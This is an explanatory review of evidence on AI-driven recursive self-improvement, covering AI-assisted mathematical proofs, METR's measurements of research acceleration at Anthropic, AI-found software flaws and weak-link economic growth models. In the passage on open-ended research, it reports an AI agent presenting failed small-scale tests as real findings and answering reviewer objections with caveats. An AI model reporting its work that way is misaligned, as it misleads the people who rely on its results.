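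In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two METR researchers consider the most uncertain link in recursive self-improvement to be how much an increase in models' capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They review several reasons why an acceleration might not last and find the evidence for none of them overwhelming. AI companies hold much of the information that would help, such as how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing. Speed-ups measured at those companies are a start, but they do not show that the pace will keep rising.

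### The time each round takes

The equation with r models improvement as continuous, as if each slightly better system could immediately help build the next. In practice, developers must first train each new model, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so AI cannot reach infinite capability at a definite date, however large each improvement is.

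If research proceeds in rounds of fixed length, a mathematical singularity is impossible, but growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. If the process were continuous, the level would reach infinity in the time of a single round. In separate rounds, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With three-month rounds, this takes 15 months.

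Slow training therefore weakens the case for the equation's final moments more than the case for a large acceleration. Rounds may also become shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, and so could make them progressively faster. Developers can also improve an existing model after its main training instead of starting again. But Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much time such methods could save, and some discoveries may have to come one after another because they depend on the results of earlier experiments.

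### From AI research to the rest of technology

AI research could accelerate without other technology doing the same. In the feedback equation, A measures the quality of AI software, which can become a thousand times more efficient without any improvement in batteries, medicines or houses. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that generally surpasses people might not speed up technological progress very much. Scientific experiments, new supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time.

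MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large acceleration anyway. They note that overall progress is an average, so very large advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in particle physics or drug trials. Machine researchers could also reanalyse old data and plan each physical experiment very carefully. This argument is reasonable for knowledge but weaker for TFP, which weights each field by its effect on production. A century's worth of new theorems would raise TFP only slightly unless other industries could use them.

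An intelligence explosion could also speed up technology for a while without starting a new growth phase. Suppose that AI software improves until the world has a thousand times its present research effort, and then reaches its limit. With the whole-economy values of λ and β, technology would become about five times better in ten years, which is about 130 years of progress at the present rate. But because research would keep getting harder while effort stayed constant, growth would fall to about 4 percent a year by the end of that decade and return to 1.25 percent after 33 years. Faster growth could last longer only if research effort kept rising after the software stopped improving, which would require the economy to keep producing more computers.

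## How well do machines do science and engineering now?

The case for acceleration assumes machines that can do research at least as well as people. In September 2026, AI agents solved a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. In a test published in the summer of 2026, other agents worked on two questions in AI research and answered neither well enough for a conference paper. Machines now do very well when someone can check an answer quickly and cheaply, but much worse when the hard part is deciding what to try or noticing that an approach has failed.

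The human share of the work also varies widely. People may choose the problem, supply the main idea, or pick one good result from many bad ones, and headlines about AI discoveries rarely mention these contributions.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

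OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove this. Within about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier problems by showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid, can develop a singularity.

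The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

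The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. Many agents joined late, so the true figure is lower, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's. Still, no mathematics department could put hundreds of years of work into one problem in less than a week.

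People supplied the approach. Most researchers had looked for singularities by simulating flows on a computer and then proving that the errors were small enough. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in a 2021 dissertation, and extended it with Diego Córdoba, who had supervised the work. They combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the total has a singularity. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force it needed was too irregular for the prize problem. The agents' main contribution seems to have been making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

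Another team had already started using AI to work with their method. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it for about a year and made slow progress until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under an outside force. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work the two did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

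The result is strong evidence that machines can finish a very hard proof faster than people can, but weaker evidence that they can find a new approach. It has no immediate practical use, as Quanta Magazine points out, because real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

### Is mathematics as a whole speeding up?

One famous result could be an exception, so the rate of discovery is a better measure. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of pace in public records up to early August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result. They found that AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year. Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro answered a question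 from a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green. An OpenAI model constructed a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object that answers half of another question on Green's list. People had already been solving just under two problems a year from Green's list, so these results are only weak evidence of acceleration.

The volume of work has grown much faster. Mathematicians posted 377 preprints in combinatorics in January 2026 and 743 in July. But when Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, compared preprints from before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the later papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures, and errors in theorems were no rarer. Output per author had risen, mostly because papers had more co-authors. Brand's data stop in June, so they miss the summer's results, but they are a reason not to measure progress by counting papers.

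The Jacobian, Navier–Stokes and non-sofic results are all counterexamples, meaning single objects that break an expected rule. A search by thousands of agents suits this kind of problem because one success is enough, however many attempts fail. Three cases are too few to establish that machines are better at building counterexamples than at proving general rules, but the pattern fits how these systems work.

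### Why cheap checking helps so much

A model that finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 10,000 would still be an excellent researcher if its attempts were easy to check. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 of them give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a program such as Lean can check them all with little effort. If an expert needed an hour to judge each attempt, finding a valid one could take five years of full-time work, and the model would be almost useless.

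People still have to confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one they meant to prove. They may also struggle to learn anything from a correct proof. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent as "the most horrendous I have ever read". Unreadable proofs are a problem if mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere, but less of one if other machines will build on the result.

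Finding security flaws in software is similar, since an attack either works or fails. METR compared the flaws disclosed in 2026 with the total for 2025:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 11% |
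| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Disclosures rose sharply even without counting the flaws credited to AI. People may have used AI without mentioning it, or fear of AI-assisted attacks may have led companies to search harder. Disclosures of the most serious flaws rose less than disclosures of other flaws. Across all software, the number of newly catalogued flaws grew 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to be exploiting grew only 10 percent. Attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so that gap may still close.

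These searches can need little human expertise. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. But Anthropic's specialists had trained the model and chosen its targets, and METR notes that such expertise can be easy to miss when the prompt is simple.

Having results that are easy to check does not guarantee fast progress. METR also tracked seven efforts to improve or speed up algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them. A chess program's strength is easy to measure, for example, but the open-source program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year, and a language model had contributed only one small change. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five credited contributions,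 accounting for a fairly small part of the total progress.

Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle. People may have spent much more on searching for security flaws than on improving algorithms, or the algorithms may be harder for machines. AI companies may also be keeping their best results secret. The improvements they announce can be smaller than they sound. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important part of the software behind Gemini 23 percent faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent. None of these records extends beyond early August, and at least one has only one entry a year, so they would not show an acceleration that began in the autumn.

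### Writing software

Software engineering has a less exact form of checking. Programmers write tests, and a program that passes them probably works. In October 2026 the developer Theo Browne published a complete rewrite of the TypeScript compiler, a program that translates and checks code, in the language Rust. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all 1.3 million lines. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026), a working version took two weeks and cost about $24,000. Browne never read the code, but it passes all 181,711 tests carried over from the original and runs 1.61 times as fast. An earlier attempt with a different AI tool cost more than $420,000 over several months and reached about 84 percent compatibility.

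This is a huge amount of engineering, but people had already settled nearly every question about what the program should do. The original compiler served as an exact specification and came with tests for almost every feature, while most new software has neither.

Tests also miss things that matter to people. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. That research used agents from before March 2026. Newer ones probably do better, but a benchmark that counts passed tests would not show whether they do.

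### AI research inside the companies

The feedback loop depends on AI research, which includes both tasks that are easy to check, such as making a training program faster, and open-ended tasks, such as deciding which idea deserves a large experiment.

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

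More code does not mean proportionally more research. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a note by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate that this would raise the total output of a researcher who used to spend half of the working day on coding by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. It also assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the estimate would be too low if AI helps with other work.

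OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varied by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

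OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

People still came up with most of the research ideas at OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the researchers responsible for the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was human but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible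 for later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would stay better at producing ideas for much longer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

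### Has AI progress become faster?

These figures describe how companies use AI, but the question that matters for an intelligence explosion is whether AI progress itself has sped up. The best evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR's researchers about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. The researchers also interviewed about 15 staff members, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

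On a METR index that combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

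AI's share of this increase is less certain. METR estimates it at about 80 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right and the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to about 1.2 without AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and seldom by making its own contributions.

Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

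The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at everything else. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR accepts no payment for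 its assessments.

Some support comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. On those three, two straight lines with different slopes predicted held-out data better than a smoothly accelerating curve did. This looks more like a single change of pace than the continuous acceleration of an intelligence explosion. The apparent cause was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

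METR's result can be reconciled with its earlier finding that public algorithms were not improving any faster if companies keep their discoveries private, or if AI mostly helps them with work that no public contest measures, such as preparing training tasks. Either way, a doubled pace does not show that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Progress can speed up for a while just because companies are handing more of the work to machines. OpenAI's researchers, for example, were running 11 times as much agent work per person in October as in May.

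### Open-ended questions

Most tests of machine researchers give them a number to improve, and machines do well on these tests. According to AI Central, ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran 1,773 experiments on its own and found 105 new designs for one component of language models, all with leading results in controlled tests. About one experiment in 17 succeeded, which is enough when a computer runs and scores them all.

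In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a harder task: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access to answer each question. It could not have looked up the original results because they were not public. The original researchers graded the agent's papers.

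The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised and never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions, but the agent responded by adding caveats. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The experts gave the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

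Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's setup probably didn't cause them. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since, and recent progress has been so fast that the result is a poor guide to what those models can do.

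Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 did well enough to be accepted at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Peer review is also a much easier test than the judgment of an expert who has spent months on the same question.

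The agent failed mainly in judgment. Either it did not recognise that its work was inadequate, or it did and still did not start again. More computing power would not obviously have helped, since the agent left so much of its budget unused. If newer models still have this weakness, a million of them would produce many bad papers, and people would have to search through them for the good ones.

### Biology, materials and hardware

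Checking is much slower in the laboratory sciences. Finding out whether a drug works means testing it on cells, then animals, then patients whose illness may take months or years to respond. METR's survey of discoveries has no series for biology, chemistry or physics. METR notes that scientists in these fields mostly judge one another's work by its quality, and that where a single number measures progress, checking usually takes few resources.

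AI is already an important instrument in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on large databases of known protein structures, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) describes a new generation of drugs, soon to reach the market, that began with the analysis of massive datasets instead of a scientist's hypothesis, and predicts that robots will run laboratories around the clock while AI plans the next experiment. This is plausible, but it is mostly a forecast. Experiments in these laboratories would still have to wait for cells to grow. When a promising drug is found in a dataset, it is also unclear who framed the question and whether the drug will turn out better than one found in the usual way.

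There are also early examples in hardware. Atomic Machines, a company that came out of secrecy in October 2026 with $250 million in funding, uses a chain of 13 automated machines to build tiny devices from design files. According to AI Central, it uses techniques from language models to explore combinations of materials and shapes, and its first product is a switch for the power systems of AI data centres. A product is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show how much of the design came from AI rather than the company's engineers.

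The best-known study of AI in materials science turned out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described an experiment with more than a thousand scientists at a large American company. It reported that those with access to an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Economists praised the paper although they had no means of checking its figures, and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper is not evidence for or against AI's usefulness in research.

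In the laboratory sciences, the claim that machines outperform people at research is still unproven. They can outperform people at particular steps, such as predicting the shape of a protein. How much that speeds up research depends on how long the other steps take.

### Does AI make science broader or narrower?

Machines could speed up research and still make it worse by drawing scientists towards questions that machines handle well. Brand found that titles and abstracts in AI research have become more alike since November 2022, and that many more of them mention language models. Brand suggests that the biggest effect of language models on open academic science so far may have been more research about language models. But popular new technologies attract researchers anyway, so these findings do not show that using AI tools narrows what people study.

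A much larger study, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues, comes closer to that question. It compared papers that used AI with those that did not, across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted papers covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and the scientists who built on them engaged with one another 22 percent less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws scientists towards established topics. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't, and most of the papers date from before AI agents could do research. The narrowing of topics is also small compared with the threefold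 difference in output.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that AI predicts well within existing theories but does not replace them. In the nineteenth century, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found them most common on low ground, where he believed bad air collected. The pattern was real, but it arose because low-lying districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths even more accurately than he did, but it would not have discovered that the disease came from water, because the records described air and elevation.

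Einstein's theory of special relativity is a similar case. At first it explained the known measurements about as well as Hendrik Lorentz's older theory did, so a system that looks only for accurate predictions would have had no reason to invent it. Its advantage was that it led to further discoveries, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

This is a good argument about systems that learn only to predict a fixed set of data. It applies less well to recent models, which also learn from their own checked attempts at problems and so are not limited to repeating the patterns in their data. As late as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could say that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery. METR suggests that this newer training may explain why that changed so quickly.

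The Navier–Stokes proof fits neither view perfectly. Most specialists were using computer simulations, so a system that only imitated the field would have done the same. The agents instead succeeded with an approach that few people had taken. But they did not have to invent it, because Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had already shown that it was promising. The Jacobian counterexample and the non-sofic group also answered questions that people had posed. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, draws the same distinction in a reply to a reader, which predicts huge further improvements in engineering but says there is little evidence for insights that change a field.

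Most human scientists never found a new theory either, and much technological progress comes from working out the consequences of existing ideas. Machines that could do only this might still speed up technology considerably, because people have left many good ideas unfinished for lack of time. The supply of new human ideas would limit progress only after the machines had worked through that backlog, and nobody knows how large it is.

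## Would the tasks that stay slow hold back the rest?

Machines do some parts of research very well and other parts badly. How much they speed up the whole depends on whether doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more, according to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Reading scans is only part of the job, and when software does it quickly, the radiologist's other tasks determine how many patients a hospital can treat.

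Slow but essential tasks like these are weak links, and the bottleneck view of AI rests on them.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Economists describe weak links with the CES function, which Hanson used to combine old and new ways of producing. Here it combines tasks. If Y_i is the amount done of task i, and all tasks are equally important, total output is

Y = (average of Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

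where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Y_i)

This is the harmonic mean, in which small values count most. Suppose ten workers each do a different one of ten tasks and produce one unit, so total output is 1. Then machines start doing nine of the tasks for free, in unlimited amounts. For those nine, 1/Y_i is zero, so the average of 1/Y_i falls from 1 to 0.1 and output rises tenfold. If the nine displaced workers also move to the tenth task, the ten workers together produce ten units of it. The average falls to 0.01, and output is 100 times its original level.

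The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Gain if the displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

If the elasticity were 1 or more, no task would be essential, and making even one task free would make output infinite. That is a good reason to think the true value is below 1.

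All the gains in the table happen only once, and afterwards output grows only as fast as the tenth task does. But a one-time gain can still be enormous. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than 230 years. If machines took over the nine tasks over 30 years, growth would average about 17 percent a year, and people living then would have good reason to think a new growth phase had begun.

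### From farms and factories to research

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often become a smaller part of the economy. Farming is the clearest example. Food became cheap, and people now spend most of their money on things that are still expensive to produce. Aghion and colleagues built this effect into a model of automation. In one version, people still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero, because the few tasks they keep are essential and costly.

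Weak links could also remain after every task is automated. The fastest computer of 2016 was about 10^11 times as fast as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much heat they can turn into electricity. A superintelligent machine would face the same laws. It could understand more of what people already know than any human researcher, but Aghion and colleagues note that it would not change which ideas there are to discover.

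Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link formula to a research team with a fixed budget. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than wages, such as instruments, materials and buildings. If the elasticity is 0.5 and some tasks become infinitely productive, research becomes 1/s² times as fast, where s is the share of present spending that goes to the tasks that do not improve. The share is squared because the team can move its whole budget to those tasks, just as the displaced workers moved to the tenth task.

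| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending on the other tasks | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-wage inputs | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All non-wage inputs | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The table shows why the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them. To make research ten times as fast, machines must take over about half of what human researchers now do, however good the machines are at it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. Those geniuses would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks cannot be done on a computer.

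The last two rows are optimistic, because they assume that telescopes, chemicals and laboratories also become infinitely productive. Suppose instead that half of the non-wage spending goes to equipment and materials that AI does not improve. By the same formula, automating 90 percent of the human tasks would make research about 18 times as fast. Automating all of them would make it 36 times as fast, and the remaining limit would come from the equipment and materials.

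The elasticity of 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated how far a team's success depends on its weaker members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median field had an elasticity of about 0.5. Because the study looked at colleagues of different ability rather than at different tasks, it gives only indirect evidence of whether better analysis can replace laboratory time. Jones also points out that a computer can solve the equations behind a large statistical study in a minute, while an economist would need a lifetime to solve them by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is persuasive evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it cannot show whether the value is 0.3 or 0.7.

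Weak links can also slow growth a second time. The economy combines the results of many research fields, and if those results are hard to substitute for one another, the slowest fields again count most. (Growth can still explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, in a 2026 model of linked research fields by Tom Davidson and others.)

### How much past growth came from automation?

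*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure weak links in a real economy, though the numbers in the March 2026 draft may change. It treats production as a fixed list of essential tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. Because the two costs are equal at that point, the firm gains only later, as machines keep improving and people hardly do.

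This leads to a simple equation:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth except better machines. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that general improvement was at most −0.1 percent a year. These figures imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

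Official statistics cover productivity and income, with separate figures for farming and four other industries, but no statistics record which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the literature. For each sector, the tool listed the essential tasks that already existed at the start of the period and estimated how far firms had automated each one at various dates. For private business, the estimated share of tasks automated rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, on average, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks people were still doing.

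The method also needs an assumption about which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. It seems reasonable as a rule about averages.

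They then estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 percent, and by the equation above, better machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, TFP growth would have been lower by about half in retail and software, 57 percent in car-making and 20 percent in computers. In farming, stopping in 1950 would have lowered TFP growth by 28 percent.

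The 87 percent figure depends on uncertain assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity between tasks is 0.1 instead of the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, and rises to 134 percent, which would mean shrinking productivity, if the elasticity is 0.5. ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate matter even more. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the guaranteed loss from freezing automation would be close to zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of an earlier draft, attributes around half of past growth to automation, though it may use a different measure.

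Computers provide evidence for weak links that does not depend on ChatGPT. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent in recent years. When the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on something that becomes very cheap, even if they use far more of it.

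### Free software and free thinking

The same formula gives small gains from automating one part of today's economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. Unlimited free software would raise total output by about 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines that do all the thinking work people now do on computers, which they take to be a third of the economy. Making all of that work free and unlimited would raise output by only 18 percent if the elasticity is 0.3.

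These calculations assume that nothing else changes, so displaced workers do not take other jobs. If they all moved to the jobs machines cannot do, and were as good at them as the people already there, labour on those jobs would double and the formula would give a gain of 48 percent instead of 18. In practice, few lawyers could do an electrician's job well without retraining, so the gain would probably start near 18 percent and grow as people retrained.

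More importantly, the model leaves out the discovery of ideas. If thinking were free, research would also speed up, which would improve the tasks that were not automated.

### Two simulated futures

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti assume that research improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. This feedback raises growth, while the tasks that stay slow limit it. The first simulation assumes that machines improve as they have in private business since 1950. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve.

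If past trends continue, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant 2 percent growth. Over the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

After that it matters enormously. If 3 percent of tasks stay with people, growth eventually sinks to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines take over everything at some date, growth explodes. In between, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth settles at

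long-run growth = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly the feedback amplifies itself. With 1 percent population growth and their value of 0.95 for Φ, this is 19 percent a year. With a Φ of 0.90 it would be 9 percent, and at 1 or above growth explodes. Their own rough check against the data puts Φ at about 1. So even the cautious simulation does not show that AI leaves growth near 2 percent for good. It shows that the change could take more than a century, after which the outcome depends on numbers that nobody can measure precisely.

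The second simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential task must always stay with people. Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk give newer results for this scenario, with growth reaching 13 percent in 2040. The more useful result is that income takes about 40 years to become infinite once machines across the whole economy start improving like computers. The date of 2060 means little in itself, because that improvement did not start in 2020.

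### Which delays in research could be shortened?

Clinical trials, long experiments, large instruments and official approvals are the usual examples of weak links in research. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but thinks it might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. How right he is depends on why each task is slow.

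Some studies measure what happens over a fixed period, so they can't be shortened. A trial of whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years. Other trials end once a set number of events has occurred, and enrolling more patients can shorten them. If a heart drug trial needs 300 heart attacks and 3 percent of the patients have one each year, the trial takes two years with 5,000 patients and one year with 10,000. Similarly, a larger particle detector collects rare events sooner. But each additional patient costs money, and some diseases are too rare for a trial to enroll more patients.

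Institutions cause other delays, and these can change quickly. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation less than a year after the virus's genome was published. Companies ran stages in parallel that they would normally have run in sequence, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases. People decide how long official reviews take, but they may still want careful ones, and a large number of machine-designed drugs might make regulators more cautious.

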